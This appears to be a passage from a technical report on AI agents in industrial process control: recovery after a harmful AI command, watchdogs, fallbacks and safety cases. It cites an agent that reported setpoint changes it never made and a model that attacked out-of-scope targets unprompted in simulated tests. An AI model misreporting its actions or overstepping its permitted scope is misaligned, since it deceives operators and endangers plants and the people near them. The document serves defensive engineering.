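A wrong command is most dangerous when the screen shows nothing wrong. Operators have a good chance of recovering from a wrong command or a faulty display alone. If the example vessel is overheating and the display is right, the operator can switch off the heater. If the display is wrong but the vessel is at 80 °C, the operator has time to find the fault. But if an agent has set 180 °C while the screen still shows 80 °C, the operator has no reason to intervene and the alarm may not sound.

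A false temperature display can be worse than acknowledging the alarm, because it can also make operators distrust the trip. The arithmetic doesn't show this difference, since the trip and the relief valve remain in both cases. When the safety system cuts the heater's power at 110 °C, an operator whose display reads 80 °C will probably suspect the trip. If the plant's procedures allow a restart with a suspect trip bypassed, the heater comes back on with only the relief valve left as protection.

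An attacker could create this combination on purpose. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that, in a laboratory, frontier AI models achieved all eight attack objectives on an isolated industrial test system. The combination can also arise by accident if one agent both acts on the plant and reports on it. One of Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes it had never made. The opposite error, in which an agent makes a change and doesn't report it to operators, would be more dangerous.

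The best defence is a reading that the AI can't influence. HSE suggests comparing the protective system's measurement with the control system's. On the invented vessel, fixed software that sounds an alarm when the two thermometers are 5 °C apart would give warning long before the trip. The comparison needs a continuous reading. Buncefield's high-level switch could only signal that petrol had reached it, so until then a failed switch looked the same as a working one. HSE prefers continuous transmitters to switches for protective systems.

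### Worst cases by sector

How bad the outcome is and how much a trip helps depend on the industry. The comparison below is rough because a small site in a hazardous sector can be safer than a large site in a milder one.

| Sector | Plausible worst case | Does shutting down make it safe? | What may still help if the control system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Explosion, fire or toxic release beyond the site | Only if the reaction stops as well | Trip, relief valve, bund |
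| Gas supply | Excess pressure, with fires in many buildings | Usually, though customers lose heating | Mechanical regulators, relief valves |
| Water | Unsafe water reaches customers | Only briefly, because supply and pressure fall | Stored water, laboratory tests, manual valves |
| Electricity | Regional blackout | Not for the customers, and it can spread the failure | Protective relays, customers' own generators |
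| Data-centre cooling | Servers overheat and services stop | Not unless the servers shut down too | Temperature cut-outs in the servers |

Chemical reactions that produce heat are among the hardest processes to protect. Cutting the heater's power makes the example vessel safe, but a runaway reaction supplies its own heat and may need emergency cooling or a chemical that stops it. HSE warns that losing a single service, such as cooling or stirring, can start a runaway. A speed sensor can miss a stirring failure because the shaft still turns at the right speed if the blades come off, so HSE recommends measuring torque instead. An AI could also make a relief valve inadequate by changing the recipe. If the reaction then produced more vapour than the valve was designed for, the vessel could burst even though the valve opened correctly.

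A gas network carries the hazard into people's homes, where there is no bund or site fence to protect them. The mechanical regulators in the Merrimack Valley had no software for an AI to alter, but the primary and the backup still failed together. A mechanical backup is harder for an AI to reach, but it isn't necessarily independent of the primary.

Water systems usually leave more time to catch a wrong command, because treated water often sits in storage before anyone drinks it. That time helps only if someone tests the water, because the harm can't be undone once people drink it. Physical limits also help, since a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chemical is safe at any setpoint. Help Net Security reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing pressure loss and flooding. It adds that nobody has publicly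 attributed these attacks to AI.

Protective equipment can spread a failure through the electricity grid. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line saves that line but pushes its current onto the others, as in the 2003 blackout. Disconnecting equipment whenever in doubt would therefore be a cautious policy for an AI in a chemical plant but a reckless one in a grid control room. According to the FBI, attackers also caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The grid can usually survive the loss of a single power station, so the AI risk that deserves most attention in this sector is one wrong command sent to many sites at once.

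A wrong command does the least direct harm in data-centre cooling. It can overheat servers within minutes, but they can shut themselves down before they are damaged, and the building holds no store of energy comparable to a petrol tank. The indirect harm depends on who uses the servers. An outage might only delay video streaming, but it could also remove a protection layer elsewhere by cutting off a hospital's records or another plant's remote monitoring.

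## How operators stop the AI and recover the process

Operators recover from a harmful write in six steps: they notice the problem, remove the AI's authority, stabilise the process, find what the AI changed, restore it, and decide whether to reconnect the AI. The first three steps have to fit within the process safety time, while the others can take days. An error by a read-only assistant needs a different recovery, because the process may not have changed.

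### Withdrawing advice

Operators can take a read-only assistant off the screen without disturbing the process. It is harder to find the people who saw its wrong advice and check what they decided. If the assistant on the invented vessel has underestimated the heat loss for three weeks, engineers have to review every setpoint change and postponed repair that relied on the estimate. Decisions to do nothing are the hardest to find, because an operator who read that all was well and took no action left no log entry. The plant therefore needs its own record of what the assistant displayed, when and to whom.

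An assistant's wrong advice also stays in shift notes and work orders. If the assistant later searches these records, it may find its own mistake and treat it as evidence. Staff should mark such entries as withdrawn instead of deleting them, because an investigator will need to see what people read at the time.

Once someone has acted on the advice, the process needs the same recovery as after a write by the AI.

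### Noticing that the AI has failed

An AI that stops responding is easy to detect automatically. Its software sends a heartbeat, a signal that repeats at a fixed interval. If the heartbeat stops, a separate timer on the plant's side, called a watchdog, switches control from the AI to the fallback, which is conventional automatic or manual control. If the example vessel's agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the watchdog allows 30 seconds after the last one, the fallback starts 20 to 30 seconds after a crash. With a shorter limit, the watchdog would react faster, but it would also start the fallback whenever the network lost a message or two.

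The heartbeat should be a number that increases with each signal, since a plain "on" signal can stay on after the software behind it has frozen. It also has to come from the part of the software that makes the decisions, because a separate program could keep sending a heartbeat after the agent had stalled. The server's diagnostics were misleading in the same way in Ohio in 2003, when they showed every process running while no alarms reached the operators.

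A language-model agent needs one time limit for its heartbeat and a longer one for its decisions. On the real heaters, Vyas and Mercangöz's model took an average of more than 30 seconds per decision, so a watchdog that required a decision every 30 seconds would have repeatedly taken a working controller out of service. A plant could allow 30 seconds for the heartbeat and two minutes for a decision, if both limits are short enough for the process.

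A watchdog does not detect an agent that runs normally but makes wrong decisions. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's output. On the hypothetical vessel, the thresholds might be five refused commands in a row, or five minutes at full heater power.

People may still be the first to notice a problem, and not necessarily on a screen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that cyberattacks interrupted water or wastewater operations in at least seven US states in late July 2026. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, discovered the attack there because a pump at the treatment plant wasn't working.

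### Cutting the AI off

Operators need a switch on the plant's side that makes the command guard reject every command the AI sends. Telling the AI to stop is not enough, because it may misread the instruction. The switch should block writing but still allow reading, so that the plant keeps its displays and its records of the incident.

Some commands may still run after the operator cuts off the agent. A system like Zhao and colleagues' holds approved requests in a queue, and a machine like Penkov and colleagues' runs a whole recipe after the agent has uploaded it. The switch that cuts off the agent should therefore also empty the queue, and the operator has to decide whether to abort the recipe.

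Disconnecting the AI does not undo its last command. Suppose the guard has failed and an agent has set the hypothetical vessel to 180 °C. The alarm sounds at minute 10, and the operator disconnects the agent at minute 11. The PID controller still has the 180 °C setpoint in memory, so it keeps the heater on without the AI.

At minute 12, with the vessel at 104 °C, the operator restores the setpoint to 80 °C. The heater may still not turn down, because of integral windup. In 12 minutes the integral term has grown from 30 to about 560 per cent, and the new error of −24 °C subtracts only 120 percentage points. Without anti-windup, the heater would stay fully on for almost 12 more minutes. If the trip also failed, the vessel would reach its damage temperature at minute 20, before the heater turned down. With anti-windup, the heater would turn off at once. An operator who isn't sure whether the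 controller has anti-windup should switch off the heater's power before correcting the setpoint.

### What takes over

CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a mechanism that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. This leaves operators three main choices for a loop whose setpoint the AI has been writing.

| Fallback | On the invented vessel | When it works well | When it is dangerous |
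|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The PID controller keeps the AI's last setpoint | A short loss of connection during steady running | The last value was wrong, or was meant to be temporary |
| Return to a stored setpoint | The PID controller goes to 80 °C | The AI's recent commands are suspect | The stored value doesn't suit the present product or the state of the plant |
| Go to manual | The heater keeps its present power until a person changes it | The controller's tuning, logic or thermometer is suspect | Nobody is free to watch, or the process changes too fast for a person |

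Holding the last value is dangerous if, for example, an agent raises the setpoint to 90 °C for a 20-minute heating stage and crashes after five minutes. The vessel then stays at 90 °C until somebody notices, which could be the next morning.

Automatically restoring a stored setpoint would fix that case but could cause an accident in another. If an operator has lowered the setpoint to 70 °C for a repair and the agent crashes, a watchdog that restores 80 °C will turn up the heater while technicians are working on the vessel.

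In manual mode, a person has to make every correction. If an inflow of cold liquid cools the vessel by about 1 °C a minute, an operator who can accept a drift of 5 °C has to check the vessel every five minutes. With 12 such vessels, the operator has 25 seconds for each.

A reasonable compromise for the vessel is to hold the AI's last setpoint for a minute, in case the connection returns, and then go back to the last setpoint a person chose. The guard already stores that setpoint for its cumulative limit, and the AI must not be able to change it. An operator's hold should override both steps, and the loop should go to manual only after a person has accepted the switch.

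### Taking over without a jump

If the AI has been setting the heater's power directly, a standby PID controller has to take over the output as well. Suppose the AI is holding the example vessel at 80 °C with 65 per cent power during an inflow of cold liquid. The standby controller's integral term is still at 30 per cent from before the inflow. If the controller takes over in this state, the power drops from 65 to 30 per cent and the vessel starts to cool.

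Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by starting the new controller from the output already in force. The controller sets its integral term to

$$I_0=u_0-K_p\,e_0-K_d\,\dot e_0$$

where u₀ is the present heater power, e₀ the present error and ė₀ its rate of change. At a steady 80 °C the last two terms are zero, so the integral term starts at 65 per cent and the heater doesn't notice­ably change its power.

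Bumpless transfer is harmful when the AI's last output was the problem. If the AI has driven the heater to full power and the vessel is at 90 °C and rising by 2 °C a minute, bumpless transfer starts the integral term at 158 per cent. The heater starts at full power and decreases gradually, and the vessel peaks at about 96 °C. A controller that had kept its old integral term of 30 per cent would have turned the heater off immediately. Operators therefore need a smooth transfer for routine changeovers and an abrupt one for emergencies.

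Many controllers have a related feature, setpoint tracking, which makes the setpoint follow the measurement while the loop is in manual. This prevents a jump when the operator returns the loop to automatic. But if the vessel is at 95 °C at that moment, 95 °C becomes the new setpoint.

### The time budget

All the steps that bring the process under control have to fit within the process safety time:

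$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{respond}}<20\ \text{minutes}$$

The last term is the time the vessel takes to stop warming after someone switches off the power. In this example, the heater is still hot and adds another 2 °C over two minutes. The table shows three responses to a heater that sticks fully on at minute 0. It leaves out the trip.

| | Alarm, slow response | Alarm, rehearsed response | Early warning, slow response |
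|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Minute 10 | Minute 10 | Minute 2 |
| Diagnosis complete | Minute 16 | Minute 11 | Minute 8 |
| Decision made | Minute 18 | Minute 12 | Minute 10 |
| Heater off | Minute 20 | Minute 13 | Minute 12 |
| Temperature at that point | 120 °C | 106 °C | 104 °C |
| Peak temperature | 122 °C | 108 °C | 106 °C |

An operator may reasonably need ten minutes to understand an unexpected fault and act on it. In this example, the vessel reaches its damage temperature ten minutes after the alarm, just as the operator switches off the heater, and the remaining heat takes it 2 °C higher. In reality the trip would have acted at minute 15, but a plant where operators respond this slowly depends entirely on the trip and can't count the operator as a protection layer.

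Training can help operators respond faster, as in the second column, but an earlier warning helps even a slow operator. The third column assumes a fixed rule that compares the heater's measured power with the power the controller requests, and warns if the two disagree for two minutes. When the heater sticks, this difference appears long before the temperature is alarming. The rule would not detect a wrong setpoint, because the controller would then request full power and the heater's power would match the request. That case needs a separate rule, such as one that warns whenever the setpoint is far from the last one a person chose.

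### Oldsmar, 2021

The best-known example of a quick reversal comes from a process that gives operators far more time to react. On 5 February 2021, the sodium hydroxide (lye) setting at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. A staff member noticed and immediately changed it back. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* reports that this happened before the control software raised an alarm and that the treatment process was unaffected.

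The plant also had plenty of time to catch the change. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said at the time that pH alarms would have alerted staff if they had missed it, according to the American civil engineers' society, ASCE (2021). Investigators estimated that the affected water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply, Good Morning America reported. That is at least 72 times the process safety time of the invented vessel.

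Officials first described the event as a hack, but the cause is now in doubt. In March 2023 Braithwaite, by then no longer city manager, called it a "non-event" that staff had resolved in two minutes, and blamed an employee's mistake (Route Fifty, *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error*, 2023). The next month the FBI told Bay News 9 (2023) and other outlets that it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. The FBI's statement doesn't establish that an employee caused the event. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the water sector's information-sharing centre suggested early on that someone had meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros.

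The operator didn't need to know the cause to restore the setpoint, and waiting to find out would have been a mistake. The cause matters afterwards, because an intruder would have to be locked out to prevent another change, while a typing error wouldn't require that. Likewise, when a plant uses an AI agent, staff still have to find out, once the process is stable, whether a wrong value came from the agent, a colleague or someone using the agent's account.

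### Finding and restoring what the AI changed

Resetting only the setpoint that caused the alarm can leave other changes in place. The guard's log is the right starting point for finding them because it lists the commands that passed through the guard, and agents sometimes report their own actions falsely. Staff also have to compare the current setpoints, modes, gains, alarm limits, shelved alarms and control programs with a record of how they should be. CISA and its partners call this a known good state and advise plants to maintain one.

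The comparison can reveal changes that have had no visible effect yet. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency about the July attacks, reports that at least one organisation discovered altered controller files after noticing differences in the control logic at several of its sites.

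Backups need checking too. If an agent cut the vessel's proportional gain on Monday and nobody noticed until Friday, every backup from Tuesday onwards contains the wrong gain. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to verify that a backup contains no malicious logic before restoring it. They also advise checking a controller's program before turning its key switch to "run", because that locks in whatever program is loaded.

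It makes sense to restore the trips and alarm limits first, then the control program and its gains, and the setpoints last. If staff restart the heater before restoring the alarm limit, they have the least protection when another mistake is most likely.

### What a backup cannot restore

An operator can restore a changed value in a second, but the process takes longer to recover, and some effects are permanent. If the vessel is at 88 °C and someone restores the setpoint to 80 °C, the vessel needs at least nine minutes to cool, even with the heater off. If the product broke down at 85 °C, the batch is lost no matter how quickly the vessel cools. Closing a relief valve doesn't recover gas that has already escaped.

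The FBI and EPA warn that a loss of pressure in a water network can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Restarting the pump restores the pressure but doesn't remove the contamination, so the utility has to test the water before calling the system recovered.

Software can also ruin equipment. On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut off more than 225,000 customers. They also disabled the converters that connected substation equipment to the network by installing malicious firmware on them. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) lists these converters and wiped hard drives as the main things the attackers effectively destroyed. An AI with permission to update firmware could disable equipment in the same way by installing the wrong file, and a plant without a spare would have to wait for a delivery.

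These differences should influence what an AI may write. Quick detection and a good backup can make setpoint changes acceptable, but they offer little protection against a command that releases gas or replaces firmware.

### Running by hand

The Ukrainian companies restored power in six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand. This worked because the breakers could be operated on site and there were people who knew how to do it. During the response, the operators took the control system offline, which for a time left them with a poorer picture of the grid. About two months later, ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reported that the companies were still running under constraints.

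Manual operation can last much longer in some businesses than in others. In March 2019, a cyberattack encrypted computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Hydro. The company reported that most of its divisions produced close to their normal output using manual procedures and laborious workarounds. But in an update, it said the division that makes extruded products expected to reach only 60 per cent of normal production by 25 March. The update also said Hydro had received no reports of safety incidents.

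The Minnesota towns were better placed because they had stored water. In Braham, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The town's water tower usually holds enough water for two days. In Plymouth, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them from the mobile network and ran the sites manually.

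Operators could find it harder to take over a process that an AI has run for years, because they lose practice and the plant may remove local switches that nobody seems to need. The plant may also depend on the AI to run closer to its limits than people can manage by hand. In that case, operators should move the process to an easier condition, such as a lower temperature or a slower feed, before they take over.

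### An agent that resets the plant

Some researchers want to automate part of the recovery. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent trained at KTH, a Swedish university, to defend a small industrial network against an intruder. The network has three supervisory computers and two controllers, which manage two water tanks. All of it, including the tanks, is emulated in software. Every 30 seconds the agent can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine, renews its login credentials and changes its network address. This shuts the intruder out but can interrupt operations.

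The agent has no direct information about the intruder, so it uses six counts of network packets, such as the traffic between each controller and the supervisory computers, to estimate how far the attack has progressed. The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them every period. Le and Stadler recorded traffic from 14 days of emulated operation, trained the agent in a simulation based on it, and then ran the agent on the emulated network for 20 episodes against each of three attack strategies. Its results were close to those of an agent with complete information. However, Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* points out that the agent's guesses depend on a model of the attacker's behaviour, which the defenders of a real plant would not have.

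Training penalised the agent by 10 points for each period in which a tank was corrupted and by 3 points for each tank reset. With these penalties, an agent that looked only one period ahead would reset a tank once the chance of corruption exceeded 30 per cent, so up to 70 per cent of its resets could interrupt a healthy process. That may be acceptable for a water tank, but a reactor that needs constant cooling would require very different penalties.

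The model also assumes that a reset returns a corrupted tank to normal by the next period. A reboot may restore a controller's program, but it can't put back water that has overflowed. None of the six measurements is a water level, so the agent can't check whether the tank's condition makes a restart safe. Le and Stadler acknowledge that real actions take time, that they tested only one network, and that they have not yet considered operational safety. They plan to include safety constraints when they test the method on an industrial testbed.

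An agent like this is write-capable and has more access than most of the assistants it might protect a plant from. In the July 2026 attacks, the intruders cut utilities off from their controllers by changing network addresses and passwords. Le and Stadler's agent changes the same things, and its software then distributes the new addresses to the computers that need them. If that last step failed, the agent would also cut the plant off from its controllers. A plant that uses such an agent should therefore check each reset against the state of the process and limit how many resets the agent can make in an hour. Operators also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on any password it can change.

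### Deciding whether to reconnect

Operators can restart the plant without reconnecting the AI, but a long period without it can be tiring. After the attack, Braham kept its plant off the internet and ran it by hand with a department of two people, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). A tired shift team may want the AI back before anyone understands what went wrong, so someone outside the shift should decide when to reconnect it.

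That person should be able to explain the harmful command, name the change that prevents a repeat, and show that the corrected system handles a replay of the incident. Explaining the command may take the longest. CISA and its partners list longer recovery times among the effects of AI whose decisions are hard to understand.

A few successful replays are weak evidence that a fix works. Rosenthal's one-line correction to a prompt succeeded in all ten test runs, but an agent that still failed in a quarter of its runs would pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. An agent that failed in 1 per cent of its runs would pass 300 in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

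The plant can return the AI's authority in stages: first read-only access, then changes that each need approval, and finally changes within set limits without individual approval. Before each stage, staff should clear the AI's old plans and queued requests and give it the current state of the plant. Otherwise it may resume work on a target that was correct before the incident but no longer is.

### Drills and records

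The FBI and EPA recommend that utilities routinely test their backups, standby systems and fail-safe mechanisms, and practise manual operation. A plant with a write-capable assistant needs these records before anything goes wrong:

- the last setpoint, mode and gains that a person chose for each loop, stored where the AI can't write
- dated copies of control programs, alarm limits and network settings, going back further than a bad change is likely to stay hidden
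- the guard's log of accepted and refused commands, with the AI under its own identity
- a log of the advice the assistant displayed and the decisions people based on it
- a list of other software that uses the assistant's output
- paper copies of the manual procedures, and a list of spare controllers and converters

It can then practise the recovery in parts:

- stop the heartbeat on a test system and measure how long the fallback takes to start
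- switch off the AI in a simulator while a fault is developing, and time the operators from the first warning to a stable process
- run one loop by hand for a whole shift
- restore a backup to a spare controller and compare its program with the approved one
- send someone to the local switches at night, with the usual number of staff on duty

The time budget should use the measured times instead of the designers' estimates. If operators take ten minutes after the alarm to switch off the heater on a vessel like the hypothetical one, the plant needs an earlier warning, a slower heater or an automatic response.

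## Why a system that acts needs a safety case, and what it must show

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It combines pieces of evidence that each cover one safeguard, such as a timed drill, a guard log or a trip test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry.

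A wrong command can do harm without anyone having to believe it, so safety depends on the guard, the trip and the fallback, which different people usually design and test. Each can pass its own test while the combination fails. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, gives the example of a robot. Security testers look for familiar flaws in its software, and a safety board approves its mechanical parts, but neither checks whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously. In a plant, the network team could confirm that the AI's account is restricted and the process engineers could confirm that the trip works, while nobody checks whether a misleading journal note could lead the AI to keep a vessel at 90 °C for a month.

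### Claim, argument, evidence and context

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the facts to the claim.

Suppose a safety case claims that the AI cannot set the invented vessel above 90 °C, and its evidence is a log of 10,000 test commands above 90 °C, all of which the guard refused. The log covers only commands that reached the guard, so the safety case must also argue that the AI has no other way to change the setpoint, and give separate evidence for that. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for frontier AI that cited evidence for its claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but did not argue why that evidence was enough.

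The context is the set of conditions under which the case holds. For the example vessel, these include one named product, the current heater and an operator on every shift. If engineers install a heater twice as powerful, the test records will still be accurate, but the case will no longer apply.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) endorses advice from two safety researchers at York that the main claim should be that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. For the vessel, the claim could be that, with this product, heater and staffing, an AI moving the setpoint between 70 and 90 °C keeps the expected rate of bursts below one in 100,000 years.

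### A short case for the invented vessel

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence to start with |
|---|---|---|
| The hazardous commands are known | The AI can write only one number, so engineers can examine what happens if it is too high, too low, badly timed or changed too often | A hazard analysis by engineers, operators and maintenance staff |
| The guard blocks them whatever the model does | The guard is fixed software, and every write passes through it | Tests in which a program that sends bad commands replaces the model |
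| Protection is independent | The trip and the relief valve share nothing with the AI, the guard or the controller that could disable them together | Drawings, account rights and trip tests |
| The fallback works in time | Operators or automatic control can stabilise the vessel before damage | Timed drills |
| Any change to the model reopens the case | The plant detects each change and blocks writing until someone has reviewed it | A record of approved versions, and a test with an unapproved one |

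A reviewer should try to break each of these claims.

A list of hazardous commands contains only what its writers thought of. Any list will include 180 °C, but it may omit 88 °C for a product that breaks down at 85 °C, or a rise to 82 °C just before the shift drains the tank. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by analysing everything the guard permits instead of guessing what the AI will request. If every setpoint from 70 to 90 °C is acceptable at any time, for any duration and at any rate of change the guard allows, the AI's reasons for choosing one don't matter, but if 88 °C would ruin a product, the permitted range is too wide.

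Engineers can use a simulation to search for the sequence of permitted commands that brings the vessel closest to damage, repeating the search for each instrument and heater fault. It should find the integral windup case, in which a permitted rise of 2 °C takes the vessel past its alarm limit. The plant should also count the hazards discovered after the analysis, because several in the first year would be good evidence that the original list was incomplete.

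The claim about the guard is easier to test than any claim about the model, because the model's input can be any text, which leaves too many possibilities to test them all. On the hypothetical vessel, the setpoint is a 16-bit number, so the AI can request only 65,536 values. The current setpoint can be any of 201 values from 70.0 to 90.0 °C. A computer can therefore test the range and step-size rules on all of the roughly 13 million combinations. The rules that depend on past changes have more cases, which engineers can test at the limits or cover with a mathematical proof.

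But even a perfect guard can't stop a command that bypasses it. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. A plant can test for ways around the guard by giving a capable agent the assistant's account on a copy of the plant's network and asking it to change the setpoint by any route it can find. A failed attempt doesn't prove that no route exists, so the argument still has to rest mainly on network rules and account rights.

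The claim that the trip is independent of the AI and the guard can be wrong because of a shared dependency that no drawing shows, such as a laptop that runs the AI's tools and also programs the trip. Engineers can check for these by listing everything the trip depends on, including its power supply, software, passwords and maintenance staff, and comparing it with the same list for the AI and the guard. They need to explain any item on both lists. The plant should also record how often the trip has to act. If the AI causes this to happen more often than the risk calculation assumed, the calculation is wrong even if every part still works.

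Fallback drills can be too easy. In the earlier example of a stuck heater with an early warning and a slow response, the vessel starts at 80 °C and peaks at 106 °C. But the AI may have raised it to 90 °C before the fault, and from there it would reach 116 °C if the trip failed, only 4 °C below the temperature that causes damage. Drills should start from the worst state the AI may create, and the safety case should use the slowest drill result from any shift, including nights.

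The plant can reopen the case after a model change only if it knows about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models owned by other companies, whose updates the system's owner may not control. A model stored on the plant's own server is easier to monitor, because software can compute a checksum, a number that almost certainly changes if the file does. For a model in the cloud, the plant needs a contract that requires notice of changes, and it can also ask the model a fixed set of questions every day. These questions can miss a small change, because a language model's answers vary even when the model stays the same. New prompts, tools and reference documents can also alter an agent's behaviour, so the plant should reopen the case for those as well.

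When a safety case is reopened, only the evidence that depends on the model needs to be repeated, such as how often the model causes a demand and whether it can find a way around the guard. The 13 million guard tests remain valid because they never involved the model. A case that relies mainly on fixed equipment therefore takes less work to maintain than one that relies on the model behaving well.

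In a finished safety case, a plain list of the remaining doubts is more useful to whoever has to approve the system than a single figure such as "92 per cent confidence". *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any technique for calculating such figures would give trustworthy results in practice.

### Why trials alone fall short

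A supplier might offer to skip the argument and demonstrate safety by running the AI. Suppose the target is less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the lowest rate that IEC 61511 lets a plant assume for an ordinary control system. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda T}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, the trial has to be long enough that a system failing exactly once per 100,000 hours would get through it without a failure only 5 per cent of the time:

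$$e^{-T/100{,}000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=100{,}000\times\ln 20\approx 300{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

That is 34 years of continuous operation without a failure. If one failure occurs, the trial needs about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

Running 34 identical vessels would collect the hours in one year. But a situation that arises once a decade, such as a flood or an unusual raw material, might not occur at any of them. The formula also weights every hour equally, so a trial of quiet nights looks as convincing as one full of disturbances.

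The system has to stay unchanged while the evidence is collected. If the supplier updates the model every three months, each version runs for about 2,190 hours. A failure-free run of that length shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the version fails less than about once a month. Short trials establish even less. Even if none of the 14 live runs at the Korean air-drying plant had contained a harmful command, the same reasoning would show only that fewer than about 19 per cent of such runs contain one.

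A safety case shortens the trial by requiring less of the AI. With the invented failure probabilities used earlier for the alarm response, the trip and the relief valve, the vessel bursts once in 100,000 years if there is one demand a year. Ordinary control failures already cause 0.1 demands a year, so the AI can cause up to 0.9. Demonstrating a rate below 0.9 a year takes about 3.3 years without a demand, roughly a tenth of the time needed to demonstrate a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours. A trial on ten similar vessels could take four months. But the shorter trial is valid only if the layers are independent, and the trial gives little evidence that they are.

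Feakins and colleagues criticise many safety cases for frontier AI for relying on finding no dangerous behaviour at the time of release. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash when tested. A plant that buys a finished model has little influence over its development, but it controls the guard, the permitted range and the trip.

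Two other arguments are common for AI but weaker in a plant. One is that the model can't do harm, for example because it isn't skilled enough to get around the guard, but the next version may be. The other is that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that the system used for comparison may never have had formal certification. An average can also hide rare disasters. An AI that makes half as many mistakes as the operators could still be more dangerous if its mistakes are larger or occur on every vessel at once.

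### What a read-only assistant needs instead

A much shorter file is enough for most read-only assistants. It should show that the assistant has no route to the controllers, that every summary gives the time of its data, and that engineers have measured how often the assistant misses faults and raises false warnings. The file should also list the people and programs that use the assistant's output and explain how to withdraw a wrong statement. CISA and its partners advise plants to understand the conditions in which an AI gives unreliable results and to compare its false warnings with how often the real fault occurs.

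An assistant that cannot write to the plant may still need a full safety case. Suppose an assistant on the example vessel tells operators whether a high-temperature alarm is real. For 5 of every 100 real alarms, it wrongly reports that the thermometer is faulty, and the operators believe it. The probability that they fail to respond then rises from 0.10 to 0.145, because 5 per cent of the responses that would have succeeded now fail. This raises the risk of a burst by 45 per cent, from once in a million years to about once in 690,000.

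A full safety case is justified when a protection layer depends on what the assistant displays. This can happen when operators have no time to check its advice against another source, when the plant has removed an alarm or an inspection because the assistant seems to do the same job, or when another program starts acting on its output. The plant can ask whether a major accident could follow if the assistant gave wrong output, or no output, at the worst possible time. If so, the shorter file isn't enough.

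### Three views of how much to require

Keeping AI read-only prevents it from sending wrong commands and is easy to enforce with a one-way link. This restriction is hard to argue against for a process whose failure could kill many people and where the AI would save only a little energy. But it gives up benefits that depend on frequent adjustment, and bad advice can still influence operators. Operators may also tire of carrying out recommendations by hand, as Google's did.

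Another view is that plants' existing safety procedures are enough. Plants already analyse hazards, calculate the protection each vessel requires and review changes before making them. If engineers have shown that any setpoint from 70 to 90 °C is safe when an operator chooses it, much of that work remains valid when an AI chooses it. CISA and its partners partly support this view, as they want plants to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures and to treat AI like any other new system when integrating it.

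Change control depends on somebody noticing a change and reporting it. A supplier may update a cloud model without filling in the form that an engineer completes when replacing a heater. People also neglect the procedure. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change among the weaknesses of organisations that run hazardous processes. Reviewers who assess changes one at a time can also miss their combined effect, for example if they give an agent write access and, a year later, let it acknowledge alarms.

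The third view is that every write-capable AI needs a formal safety case. The case records how the safeguards depend on each other, which separate reviews may not do. But preparing one takes money and specialists' time that the plant could use to install a second thermometer, and both would be wasted on an AI that adjusts the temperature of an office.

The best course depends on the worst outcome the AI could contribute to. If that is a spoiled batch or an uncomfortable room, the existing hazard analysis and change control should be enough, provided that model updates count as changes. If it is a major accident, the plant should either keep the AI read-only or write a safety case. Most of the evidence would come from work the plant has to do anyway, so the safety case could be a few pages that tie that evidence together.

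### The Nimrod, and the objections to safety cases

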